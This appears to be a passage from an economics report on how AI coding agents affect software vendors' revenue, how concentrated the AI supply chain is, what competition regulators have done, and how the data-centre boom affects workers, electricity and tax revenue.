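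| Mission-critical systems | Core banking, supply chain platforms | Buy, but consider building extensions |

Regulation favours vendors because they have already spent years obtaining certificates and preparing records for auditors. A hospital that builds its own patient records system has to do that work itself. It also bears the consequences if the system fails, because companies that sell AI coding tools disclaim responsibility for the code.

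These arguments don't depend much on how well AI can program. Klotz's argument about quality does, so it is likely to become outdated sooner. It relies partly on a 2024 study that found exploitable security weaknesses in more than 62% of AI-written programs. Newer agents can also do more of the maintenance. If they became reliable enough for insurers to cover their mistakes cheaply, it would make sense for companies to build more critical systems themselves as well.

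Klotz's framework is theoretical and its ratings are judgements, but some evidence on new software fits it. *The Customer Is the Builder* searched for open-source alternatives to 12 commercial products. All six alternatives to Screen Studio, a screen recorder, and four of the five alternatives to Smallpdf, a PDF editor, appeared after February 2025, when Anthropic previewed its coding agent Claude Code. Both are narrow products whose output a customer can easily check. However, the search counted projects, not customers who had switched, and some of the matches relied on keywords.

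AI can also produce large programs quickly, but they may not be ready to use. In autumn 2026 an open-source project called the Craft suite set out to recreate 12 products, including Photoshop, Word and Excel. It reached 2.6 million lines of code within 12 days, and at least 61% of its commits listed an AI tool as co-author. The median application was rated 50% ready for real work in the project's own plans.

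A customer doesn't need a complete copy of Photoshop to replace it. On the benchmark Vibe Code Bench, nine recent models built web applications from short descriptions and scored between 86% and 92% on tests of what the applications could do. The models worked in a prepared environment, and the tests did not cover security or whether the applications would keep working a year later.

Klotz expects many companies to keep their main system and build extra parts around it. A manufacturer might keep its accounting system but write its own forecasting tool instead of buying the vendor's. The vendor would keep the customer but lose that sale, so the first sign of trouble could be slower growth rather than cancellations.

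### When customers need fewer seats

A vendor that loses seats can try to recover the revenue by charging for AI, but this is harder because AI usage costs more to provide. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service, such as computing and customer support.

Suppose a customer has 1,000 seats at $100 a month and cancels 200 of them. The vendor's gross margin is 80% on seats and 50% on AI usage.

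| | Yearly revenue | Yearly gross profit |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | $1,200,000 | $960,000 |
| After losing 200 seats | $960,000 | $768,000 |
| With $240,000 of AI usage added | $1,200,000 | $888,000 |
| With $384,000 of AI usage added | $1,344,000 | $960,000 |

If the vendor replaces the lost $240,000 of revenue with sales of AI usage, its gross profit is still 7.5% lower than before. To restore that profit, it has to sell $384,000 of AI usage. It could then report 12% revenue growth with no increase in gross profit.

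The result depends on the 50% margin. If computing became cheaper and the vendor kept the saving, it would need to sell less. Competition could push prices down instead, since customers can also buy AI from other companies.

Customers may also keep most of their seats. In the Atlanta Fed working paper, executives expected AI to reduce their headcount by only 0.7% over three years. If seats fell by the same percentage, the customer in the example would cancel seven, not 200. But a vendor that mainly sells seats for support agents is at greater risk, because AI can already resolve many support requests without human help.

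### AI agents between the user and the software

On 2 December Salesforce introduced ChatGPTforce, a plugin that lets people plan client meetings and update their sales records by talking to ChatGPT. It also connects to OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots. According to Wheatley, Salesforce had already released similar connections for Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude.

Salesforce remains important in this arrangement because it stores the records and controls who may see or change them. Its marketing chief, Desiree Motamedi, said customers' existing permissions and workflows carry over to the AI tools. But the salesperson now spends time in ChatGPT, and Salesforce's own screens matter less. If one agent looks up records for 50 salespeople, the customer may also question paying for 50 seats.

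*The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) suggests this could lead to a structure shaped like an hourglass. At the top, an AI interface takes each person's instructions. A thin layer of shared technical standards in the middle passes them to many specialised agents at the bottom, which compete to do the work.

The shared standards matter because connecting programs to one another is expensive. A company that links each of its 20 programs directly to every other has to maintain 190 connections, but only 20 if each program connects once to a common standard. Replacing a program then means replacing one connection instead of 19, so vendors can no longer rely on the difficulty of switching to keep customers.

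Klein and Wieczorek say this prediction holds only if checking the agents' work doesn't become much harder as more agents join a task, and if someone takes responsibility when several agents together produce a wrong invoice. If a few companies turned the shared standards into private gateways, control would move to those companies. The theory has had little testing, and Klein and Wieczorek founded a company that sells this kind of technology.

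ChatGPTforce could help or harm Salesforce. People who find Salesforce's software easier to use through ChatGPT may use it more, and Salesforce could charge for that use. But if their use stays the same and the software becomes easier to replace, Salesforce will have helped its rivals. Contract renewals over the next few years should show which effect is larger.

### What the accounts of Salesforce and Snowflake show

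Salesforce sells both per-user subscriptions and AI services, so its results are a useful test of whether customers are leaving. Its revenue rose by 13% to $11.63 billion in the quarter to October 2026. Informatica, a data management company that Salesforce had acquired, contributed $470 million of this (Xinhua, *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income*, 2026). Salesforce (2025) reported revenue of $10.3 billion for the same quarter a year earlier, up 9%. Without Informatica, revenue therefore grew by between 8 and 9% in the latest quarter, about the same as a year earlier.

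Even that figure may slightly overstate the growth of Salesforce's existing business, because some of the growth may come from Fin, a customer service start-up whose $3.6 billion purchase Salesforce completed during the quarter. In its second-quarter results, Salesforce also predicted that full-year subscription and support revenue would grow by slightly more than 12%, including slightly more than 3 percentage points from Informatica.

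Salesforce's steady growth of 8 or 9% is hard to reconcile with a collapse in demand for its software. But the company could have grown this much while losing seats if it raised prices or sold more AI services to the customers it kept. Benioff, its chief executive, called its seats "durable", but also said the company had lengthened its contracts across all types of customers. A customer with a three-year contract may have to wait until renewal to drop seats.

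Salesforce's cash flow looked much worse than its revenue. Operating cash flow, the cash a business generates from its normal activities, fell by 29% to $1.6 billion. Much of the fall may have little to do with AI. Salesforce borrowed $25 billion to buy back its own shares, and its forecast of 4 to 5% cash flow growth for the full year reflects that debt (Salesforce, 2026).

The company's operating profit, which excludes interest, rose by about 21%, but its net income fell by 2.5%. Earnings per share still rose by 13% because the company had about 14% fewer shares. Each of these figures could support a different conclusion about the effect of AI, so revenue without acquisitions is the better guide to demand.

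Investors were more concerned about the next quarter. Salesforce forecast revenue of $12.14 to $12.29 billion, with a midpoint about 1% below the $12.34 billion analysts expected. Its forecasts for earnings and contracted future revenue were also lower than expected. The share price fell more than 10% in response to this fairly small disappointment, which makes sense if investors saw it as a sign of slower growth for years to come.

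Snowflake stores and processes companies' data and charges by usage. It reported product revenue of $1.16 billion in the quarter to October 2025, up 29% from a year earlier. It reported year-on-year growth of 34% for the quarter to April 2026. Growth reached 45% in the quarter to October 2026, with product revenue of $1.68 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Snowflake Raises Fiscal 2027 Product-Revenue Guidance to $6.232 Billion* (2026).

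Existing customers accounted for much of this. In *Snowflake 2027财年Q3营收增长43%至17.4亿美元*, an article for the Chinese news site DoNews, 杨 (2026) reports that Snowflake's net revenue retention rose from 125% to 129%. A rate of 129% means that the same customers spend 29% more on average than they did a year earlier.

Snowflake's extra revenue has been less profitable. Its adjusted product gross margin fell from 76% to 72.6% over the year. The margin had been 74.7% in the quarter to July, according to Pulse 2.0's *Snowflake*. Product gross profit therefore grew by about 38%, while revenue grew by 45%. Each additional dollar of revenue added about 65 cents of gross profit. If the vendor in the seat example earned the same 65% on AI usage instead of 50%, it would need about $295,000 of new sales to restore its profit, rather than $384,000.

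Snowflake's growth shows that usage-based pricing can work well while customers are using more AI. It doesn't show that Salesforce would grow as fast with the same pricing, because the companies sell different products. AI projects need large amounts of well-organised data, so they create demand for Snowflake's product whatever the pricing. The published results don't separate AI computing from other costs that may have lowered the margin.

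A count of AI use is a poor substitute for revenue. Workday's total of "AI actions", for example, doesn't measure what customers paid for them or what they cost to run.

### Are companies buying less software?

National accounts show no general move from buying software to building it. *The Customer Is the Builder* reports that purchased software packages rose from 46.3% of US software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while software that companies wrote for themselves fell from 14.0% to 13.3%.

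These shares might not show the early stages of a change. The government values in-house software by what companies pay the developers who write it. If a team of five uses AI agents to build three tools instead of one, the recorded value stays the same. The data also end in 2025, before the sell-off and the release of the agents that worried investors most.

Installations show a similar pattern. Homebrew, a service for installing software on Apple computers, recorded 63,350 installations of Postman, a tool for programmers, in 2019 and 139,258 in 2026. Installations of the note-taking program Notion rose about tenfold, and AppFlowy, an open-source alternative, reached 2.4% of Notion's total. Bruno, a free rival to Postman, reached 54% of Postman's installations, but its developers started it before ChatGPT existed. The figures cover only Homebrew users who share their data, and an installation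 is not a paid subscription.

Surveys provide the best evidence that some customers have already changed their minds about buying software. McKinsey, a consultancy, collected 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June 2026. 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one piece of software or added feature because it could build the same functions itself with coding agents.

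This result fits Klotz's expectation that companies will build extra features before they replace whole systems. It doesn't show how much money vendors lost. A respondent could answer yes because of one small add-on, and the survey did not check whether the company's own version worked or was still in use.

In the 2026 Stack Overflow survey of programmers, 13,338 people who built software for their own organisations described what it was for. Most wrote small scripts or internal tools for their team, and 18.6% said they were replacing paid vendors. Much of the software people build with AI may therefore do jobs that nobody would have bought a product for.

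Vendors can lose revenue even if customers never build their own software. In the project-tracking example, buying would cost no more than building if the vendor cut its three-year price by 24%, from $54,000 to $41,000. A customer that could credibly threaten to build might get that discount at its next renewal. The lost revenue would show up in the vendor's accounts but not in surveys of forgone purchases.

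Demand can also disappear quickly once people have an alternative. Programmers posted an average of 112,934 questions a month on the website Stack Overflow in 2022, but 986 in September 2026. The decline began years before ChatGPT, so AI doesn't explain all of it. Most business customers also can't leave a software vendor as easily as programmers could leave Stack Overflow, where they had no data to move and no contract to wait out. Salesforce's longer contracts protect its revenue today, but they would also delay any sign that its customers had decided to leave.

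## Market concentration among AI suppliers and their customers

Salesforce can reach users through ChatGPT, and the accounting firm in the earlier example can save labour with AI tools, but both depend on AI suppliers. How much of the gain they keep depends partly on how many suppliers compete for their business.

The AI supply chain has four layers. Chip companies sell processors to cloud companies, which rent out computing power. AI laboratories use it to train and run models. Application companies turn the models into products such as coding agents and customer service chatbots. Some companies work in several layers. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud, trains models and sells applications.

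### Shares and revenues in late 2026

Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips, reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. Its gross margin across all products was 74.8%, so about a quarter of its revenue went on producing what it sold. Companies with close competitors can rarely charge that much more than their production costs.

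Cloud computing is less concentrated. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) gives Synergy Research Group's figures for the third quarter, when the market was worth $168 billion. Amazon had 26%, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Oracle and Alibaba had 4% each, and no other company had more than 3%.

Anthropic and OpenAI receive most of what companies spend on using AI models through APIs. Menlo Ventures (2026) estimates their shares at 55% and 31%, with Google at 9%. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and its estimate leaves out consumer subscriptions, where OpenAI is strong.

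Anthropic and OpenAI are closer in total revenue. Anthropic's run rate, its recent revenue extrapolated to a full year, was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts OpenAI's at about $70 billion. But Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, report that OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, equivalent to $40 billion a year. Either OpenAI's revenue rose steeply in the autumn or the two figures measure different things.

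Menlo values the market for business AI applications at $77.3 billion. Coding tools make up $34 billion of this and chatbots $25 billion. Coding agents from the AI laboratories account for $24 billion of the coding market, up from $1 billion a year earlier, so the companies that supply the models are also the largest competitors of many application companies.

### Measuring concentration

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms in a market. If four firms have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000. Squaring gives large firms more weight, so the index rises when firms merge. If the two smallest firms in this example merged, it would rise to 3,400.

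US authorities' 2023 merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. The authorities presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves it above that level. The 2010 guidelines set the level at 2,500 (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

The table applies the index to the three largest firms in each market. Smaller firms would add at most about 150 points.

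| Market | Shares in 2025 | Index | Shares in 2026 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | 29%, 20%, 13% | 1,410 | 26%, 19%, 16% | 1,293 |
| Companies' API spending on models | 40%, 27%, 21% | 2,770 | 55%, 31%, 9% | 4,067 |

By this measure, cloud computing is below the US threshold and becoming slightly less concentrated, while the market for models is far above it and becoming more concentrated. The result depends on how the market is defined. Anthropic and OpenAI look almost equal when counting customers instead of dollars. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 44.8% of American businesses using the payments company Ramp paid Anthropic in October, and 40.6% paid OpenAI.

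### Why the market might concentrate further

Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports, from the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering, that the company had revenue of $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026. The company spent $2.4 billion on running models for customers and $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models. A rival with the same research spending but a tenth of the customers would have had $1.6 billion in revenue and lost about $8.3 billion before paying any staff.

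Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) that economies of scale could leave the AI market to a few firms. A general-purpose model also brings economies of scope, because its developer can spread one training cost over coding, customer support and legal work. A company that trains its own model and sells only legal AI has to recover the whole cost from lawyers.

The shortage of chips strengthens this advantage. Suppliers want to know years in advance that someone will pay for new capacity, and large laboratories can make that commitment. EconoTimes puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing and related infrastructure. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). A start-up that cannot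 make such commitments may have to wait for chips or pay more for them.

Data from users could have a similar effect. When programmers accept some of an agent's changes and reject others, they show the laboratory which ones worked, and it can use this to improve the agent and attract more programmers. So far this advantage does not seem decisive. Google has billions of users, yet its share of API spending fell from 21% to 9% in a year, and Anthropic overtook OpenAI among businesses despite starting with far fewer users. Laboratories also generally promise business customers not to train on their data without permission.

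A company that already sells office software can bundle an AI assistant with it. If the assistant costs nothing extra, a rival product has to be good enough to justify a separate payment. Menlo finds that established vendors hold 91% of the market for AI applications in IT and 68% in human resources, and that their share of both has grown. Bundling may explain this, but so may the fact that these vendors hold the records that such applications need.

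Cloud companies have invested in the AI laboratories that rent their computers. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns one in OpenAI. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in a laboratory that then spends $8 billion on its services, most of the money comes back to it as revenue. Korinek and Vipra worry that a cloud company could favour its partner, for example by giving rival laboratories worse access to chips.

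These stakes do not necessarily bring control. Anthropic's business partners mainly hold non-voting shares, while a company owned by the co-founders will have 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic's dependence on its suppliers may matter more. Kahn reports that Anthropic has promised at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and SpaceXAI (the AI business of the rocket company SpaceX). Google and SpaceXAI also sell models that compete with Anthropic's.

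### Prices, switching and new entrants

Prices for a given level of ability have fallen steeply. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked the lowest price of a model that matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on a test of general knowledge. That price fell from $20 per million tokens (roughly 750,000 words) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. Kharazian reports that the average price Ramp's customers paid per million tokens fell by 21% in one month in autumn 2026, although customers switching to cheaper models can also lower the average.

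Prices can fall without strong competition, because the cost of running models has fallen too. According to Kahn's figures, Anthropic's revenue rose by 1,300% in a year, while its cost of running models for customers rose by 135%. That cost therefore fell from nearly 90 cents per dollar of revenue to roughly 15 cents. Customers may have received much better models for their money, but competition has not forced Anthropic's prices down to the cost of computing. Part of the difference pays for research, which every leading laboratory has to fund.

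Customers can leave easily. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use, and many contracts let them cut their use or stop with little or no notice. Many already pay for an alternative. In October, 56.8% of Ramp's customers paid for AI from any supplier. Since 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, at least 28.6% paid both, which is half of those that paid for AI. Some may use the two for different purposes, such as Claude for programming and ChatGPT for office work, and be slow to replace either.

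Market shares have moved quickly. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), OpenAI was far ahead among Ramp's customers until adoption of its products levelled off in late 2025, and Anthropic passed it in 2026. Anthropic's revenue growth then slowed to 45% in the third quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown partly to users disliking several of Anthropic's models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them.

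Switching AI suppliers may become harder. Anthropic now offers lower prices to companies that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. It has a strong reason to seek such contracts, because in June 2026 its contracted future revenue was only about $10.8 billion, which is small compared with its computing commitments.

New suppliers are still entering. SpaceXAI's share of Ramp's customers rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in October, and Kharazian expects a three-way race that puts pressure on prices. Even a market split equally among three suppliers would have a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 3,333, almost twice the US threshold for a highly concentrated market. Anthropic and SpaceX also joined Synergy's list of the ten largest cloud providers for the first time. But these entrants have enormous financial backing, and Synergy's chief analyst expects many newcomers to struggle to make a profit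 and some to merge.

Open-weight models are the main limit on prices for work that doesn't need the newest model. The best ones are some months behind the leading closed models. Menlo reports that open-weight models account for 19% of usage, up from 11% a year earlier, but only 4% of spending. If the usage and spending figures cover the same customers, a unit of usage costs about 18% as much with an open-weight model as with a closed one.

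Most AI spending still goes to the newest closed models. The leading model families from Anthropic and OpenAI accounted for 69.5% of AI spending among Ramp's customers in October. Laboratories can charge high prices for an ability until open-weight models match it.

Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies were adopting them because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. The chairs consider this a security risk and want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and to build up American open models. A ban would leave the affected companies with fewer alternatives to OpenAI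 and Anthropic unless American open models replaced the Chinese ones.

### Do large customers gain more than small ones?

Large firms were the first to adopt earlier forms of AI. *AI Adoption in America* (Kristina McElheran and co-authors, 2024) analysed a US Census Bureau survey of about 850,000 firms. Fewer than 6% of the firms used AI in the late 2010s, but those firms employed about 18% of workers, and most very large firms used it.

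*Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (Tania Babina and co-authors, 2024) measures a firm's investment in AI by the share of its employees with AI skills. From 2010 to 2018, firms whose share rose by one standard deviation more than others' had about 20% higher sales growth. The gains came mainly from new products and went mostly to firms that were already large, and industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated.

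Those firms had to hire specialists and collect their own data, which gave larger ones an advantage. A small business can now buy access to a leading model without hiring anyone. The median business on Ramp spends $16.32 per employee per month on AI. Even so, the St. Louis Fed finds that adoption is spreading faster among large and medium-sized businesses than among small ones. It also finds that industry matters much more than size, with information, finance and insurance well ahead of construction and restaurants. These figures leave out free tools and AI features in other software, which small firms may rely on more than large ones do.

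Businesses differ most in how much they spend on AI. The top 1% of Ramp's customers by AI spending pay a median of $10,200 per employee per month, 625 times as much as the median business. They provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive from Ramp's customers. Many are venture-backed start-ups in technology, finance and technical services, so firm size alone does not explain the gap in spending. If heavy spending gives firms an advantage, these start-ups could gain on both established firms and ordinary small businesses.

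The earlier Ramp study linked heavy spending on AI to faster employment growth, but it did not measure market share. A firm can double its staff without gaining market share if its market is growing just as fast.

AI has made it cheaper for small developers to build a product, but the surge in new iPhone apps suggests that finding customers is no easier. The trial in Kenya suggests that giving small firms access to the same AI advice can widen the gaps between them.

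Some new companies have won large markets. Menlo estimates that companies founded around AI hold 96% of the market for AI coding tools, but that figure includes the AI laboratories, which hold about 70% of the market. Coding is therefore evidence that established software companies can lose to newcomers, but weaker evidence that a small newcomer can win.

### What competition authorities have done

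The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. In a January 2025 report, FTC staff warned that such deals could limit other companies' access to computing power and engineers, make it costly for AI laboratories to change cloud provider, and give cloud companies sensitive information about the laboratories. Some deals required the laboratory to spend much of the investment on its partner's cloud. FTC staff did not accuse anyone of breaking the law in the report. Microsoft replied that its partnership with OpenAI had helped create one of the world's most successful AI start-ups and encouraged investment across the industry.

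Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the same three partnerships and closed each case without a full investigation. In 2024 it decided that Amazon's investment in Anthropic did not qualify for review because Anthropic's UK business was too small, and that Google's did not qualify because Google had not gained enough influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. Microsoft welcomed the decision and said the partnership promoted competition. The CMA closed all three cases because merger law did not apply, so the decisions do not establish that the partnerships were harmless.

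In July 2025 a CMA inquiry group concluded that competition in cloud computing was not working well, that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40% of UK spending, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year. It recommended that the CMA consider special rules for both companies. Microsoft objected that the market had never been so dynamic, and Amazon called intervention unwarranted. Amazon's three-point loss of worldwide share by late 2026 gives their objections some support, but a company can lose share to rivals that attract new customers, even if its existing customers feel unable to leave.

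In September 2025 a US federal judge, ruling in an older case about Google's search engine, barred Google from signing exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine, browser or Gemini AI app, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. The judge did not make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. Google said the judge had recognised how much AI had changed the industry, but the company also raised concerns about users' privacy.

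The European Commission has focused on companies that control access to users or content. In December 2025 it opened an investigation into Meta, which had barred rival AI chatbots from a business service on WhatsApp while keeping its own assistant there. In February 2026 the Commission told Meta that it intended to order temporary access for rivals. Meta had called the claims baseless, saying that chatbots strained its systems and that people could reach the chatbots in other ways. The Commission also began investigating whether Google uses publishers' material for AI answers on unfair terms. Google said the case could hold back innovation in a highly competitive market.

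In December 2024 the Commission approved Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, whose software helps companies share processors between tasks. It found that Nvidia probably dominated the market for data-centre graphics processors, but that customers would still have compatible alternatives to Run:ai. Nvidia has since agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, many of which can run on competitors' chips. That purchase would give the strongest chip company control over an important source of competition among AI models.

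## How national competition in AI investment affects workers

The US and Chinese governments both treat AI as a national contest, which also affects people whose work AI cannot do. Electricians get work building data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models, and households may pay higher electricity bills. Politicians also cite foreign rivals as a reason not to slow AI down.

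### Investment in the United States and China

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that the US spends about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, on data centres and their computers and communications equipment. That is a larger share of GDP than spending reached in the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the buildout will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, according to Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026). The paper behind the projection, Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026), warns that companies are borrowing more of the money in ways that hide the risk.

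Private companies make most of this investment, and government helps mainly through the tax system. A 2025 federal law lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it. It also reversed the 2022 tax change for American software developers' salaries.

In China the state pays for more of the investment directly. Bank of America estimated in June 2025 that Chinese capital spending on AI would reach 600 to 700 billion yuan ($84 to $98 billion) that year, with the government providing up to 400 billion yuan. Furman's American figure is for a later year and includes computers bought for other purposes, so the true gap is smaller than the difference between these totals, but still large.

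China's government also tries to direct where AI work is done. In an October 2026 policy document, the State Council, China's cabinet, encourages eastern regions to develop core AI industries and wants central and western regions to take on related work such as labelling data and making devices (reproduced in 凤凰网, *国务院办公厅发文：减缓人工智能应用就业替代影响*, 2026).

### Building a data centre takes more people than running it

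In December 2024, Louisiana's economic development agency announced that Meta would build a $10 billion data centre in Richland Parish, in the state's rural north-east. The agency, which wanted the project, forecast 5,000 construction workers at the peak and at least 500 permanent jobs. On those figures, Meta would invest $20 million for each permanent job, and there would be ten temporary construction jobs at the peak for each permanent one.

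In Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, the legislature's research staff reported in 2024 that a typical 250,000-square-foot data centre has about 1,500 construction workers on site at the busiest time. Once open, it employs about 50 people full time, roughly half of them contractors.

These jobs do little to help most office workers whom AI displaces. A former support agent would need years of training to become an electrician and might have to move to where companies are building.

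Some of the construction workers would also have had other work without the data centres. Furman reports that spending on non-residential construction other than data centres and power fell by 13% in a year after adjustment for costs, and that spending on factories fell by 22%. Data centres may have taken workers and money from other projects, or factory building may have slowed for other reasons and data centres employed people who would otherwise have been out of work.

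### Why the boom adds little to American output

Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what would have happened without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but this extra spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3%.

Imports explain nearly all of the difference. GDP counts only what a country produces, so when an American company buys a $100 computer from Taiwan, the $100 added as investment is subtracted again as imports. Furman assumes that about 90% of spending on computers goes abroad, compared with about 10% of spending on construction and 75% of spending on the boom as a whole. That leaves a quarter of the 1.3%, or about 0.3% of GDP, for American producers.

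*AI-related inputs drove U.S. businesses' import growth in 2025* (Monroe, 2026) also finds that changing tariffs have so far not changed where American businesses buy their inputs. Much of the manufacturing work from America's AI boom therefore goes to workers in other countries.

The table gives Furman's estimates of how GDP and unemployment differ from what they would have been without the data-centre boom.

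| Date and assumption | GDP | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026 | +0.3% | −0.1 points |
| End of 2028, if extra spending levels off at 1.6% of GDP | +0.45% | −0.25 points |
| End of 2028, if it keeps growing by 0.5% of GDP a year | +0.7% | −0.35 points |

A fall of 0.1 percentage points in the unemployment rate means about 170,000 fewer unemployed people. The rise in share prices that came with the boom has had a similar effect, because people with more wealth spend more. Together the two have raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points.

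The American economy was already close to full employment, so the extra demand also pushes up interest rates, which hurts housebuilding. If the boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, Furman's model implies growth would be about half a percentage point lower the next year and a quarter of a point lower the year after.

These estimates come from a single model and leave out any productivity gains from using AI. Furman sees signs of such gains but calls them "debatable and not large". *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), also finds small effects on productivity and employment so far.

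### Electricity, phones and computers

Data centres can raise other customers' electricity bills by increasing demand faster than companies can build power stations and lines. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions to make sure enough power stations will be available. Its independent monitor estimated that existing and expected data centres added $9.3 billion to the cost of securing this supply for the year from June 2025. That is about $140 for each of the roughly 67 million people in the region, although businesses pay part of it.

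More demand can also make electricity cheaper. Much of the cost of a grid is fixed, so each customer's share shrinks when a large new customer joins a grid with spare capacity. A 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that, between 2019 and 2024, inflation-adjusted electricity prices tended to fall in states where demand grew faster. This finding is less reassuring for places that now have to build new power stations.

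In Louisiana, the utility Entergy is building three gas-fired plants to supply Meta's data centre. Meta agreed to pay for them for 15 years, but such plants usually run for 30 years or more. Consumer groups worry that households would have to cover the remaining cost if Meta left.

AI companies also compete with consumers for memory chips, and Carollo and colleagues find that memory prices have climbed. IDC says AI orders and supply agreements now take about half of the world's memory capacity (Android Authority, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, 2026). IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise by about 29% in 2026 and sales of phones priced under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to 180 million in 2027. Workers pay these prices whether or not they use AI, and people who buy the cheapest phones have the least choice.

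### Tax relief and the number of jobs

Many American states exempt data centres from sales tax on their equipment. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks subsidies, projects that the Texas exemption will cost nearly $3.3 billion (cited in Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

A data centre can qualify for Texas's sales tax exemption by creating as few as 20 permanent jobs. Suppose a company buys $5 billion of servers and employs 250 permanent workers. At the state's 6.25% sales tax rate, the exemption saves it $312.5 million, or $1.25 million per job. The state loses revenue again each time the company replaces its servers. In a 2016 study of 11 large subsidy deals for data centres, Good Jobs First found an average cost of $1.95 million per job.

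The cost per job leaves out other benefits. Data centres pay property tax, which funds a large share of local services in parts of Virginia, and construction workers pay tax during the build. Virginia's legislative staff estimated in 2019 that 90% of the data-centre investment covered by the state's tax exemption would have gone elsewhere without it.

If that is right, the exemption worked for Virginia but may have done little for the country, because much of the investment would otherwise have gone to another state. American states compete for the same projects, so each has a reason to offer tax breaks even if they would all collect more tax by agreeing not to.

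### Must a country keep up with its rivals?

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, presents AI as a contest the United States must win. It identifies slow adoption by large organisations as an obstacle and recommends directing federal AI funding away from states with burdensome AI rules. Vice President JD Vance told *The New York Times* in May 2025 that if America paused and China did not, Americans could end up controlled by Chinese AI. OpenAI also cited Chinese competition in 2025 when it asked the federal government to override state AI laws.

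The plan does not oppose help for workers. It proposes studying AI's effect on jobs and paying for rapid retraining. But the argument from competition, when politicians use it against protecting jobs, depends on several premises:

- A country that falls behind in AI will lose income or security.
- Protecting jobs would slow adoption enough to put the country behind.
- The rival country will not protect its own workers.
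- Workers would lose more if their country fell behind than they would from displacement.

The argument is strongest for work that companies can sell across borders. If American software firms had to keep programmers they no longer needed, customers could buy from cheaper foreign firms, and the programmers might lose their jobs anyway. The argument is weaker for local work such as hospital reception, where workers do not compete with workers abroad. Adoption also brings in revenue that AI laboratories spend on their next models.

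The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, rejects the idea that the United States must choose between competitiveness and workers' rights. In October 2025 it called for stronger collective bargaining over how employers introduce AI. Bargaining may change which tasks an employer automates and how much notice workers get without stopping the employer from using AI. It could still delay adoption, and the effect on competitiveness would depend on how long the delays are.

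Some economists argue that faster automation isn't always worthwhile. The technologies that Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" replace workers but save little, so a country loses little output by adopting them slowly. In Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026), Wei Qijia, a researcher at a Chinese state institute, similarly suggests that China regulate displacement that brings no corresponding benefit to society. But officials would have to identify those cases in advance, which is difficult.

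Protecting workers may also help a country stay competitive in AI, because job losses could turn the public against the technology and slow its development. In 中国教育报's *有效减缓人工智能应用就业替代影响* (2026), a professor at Renmin University in Beijing argues that unchecked job losses would cause unemployment that society could not bear and create great resistance to AI's development.

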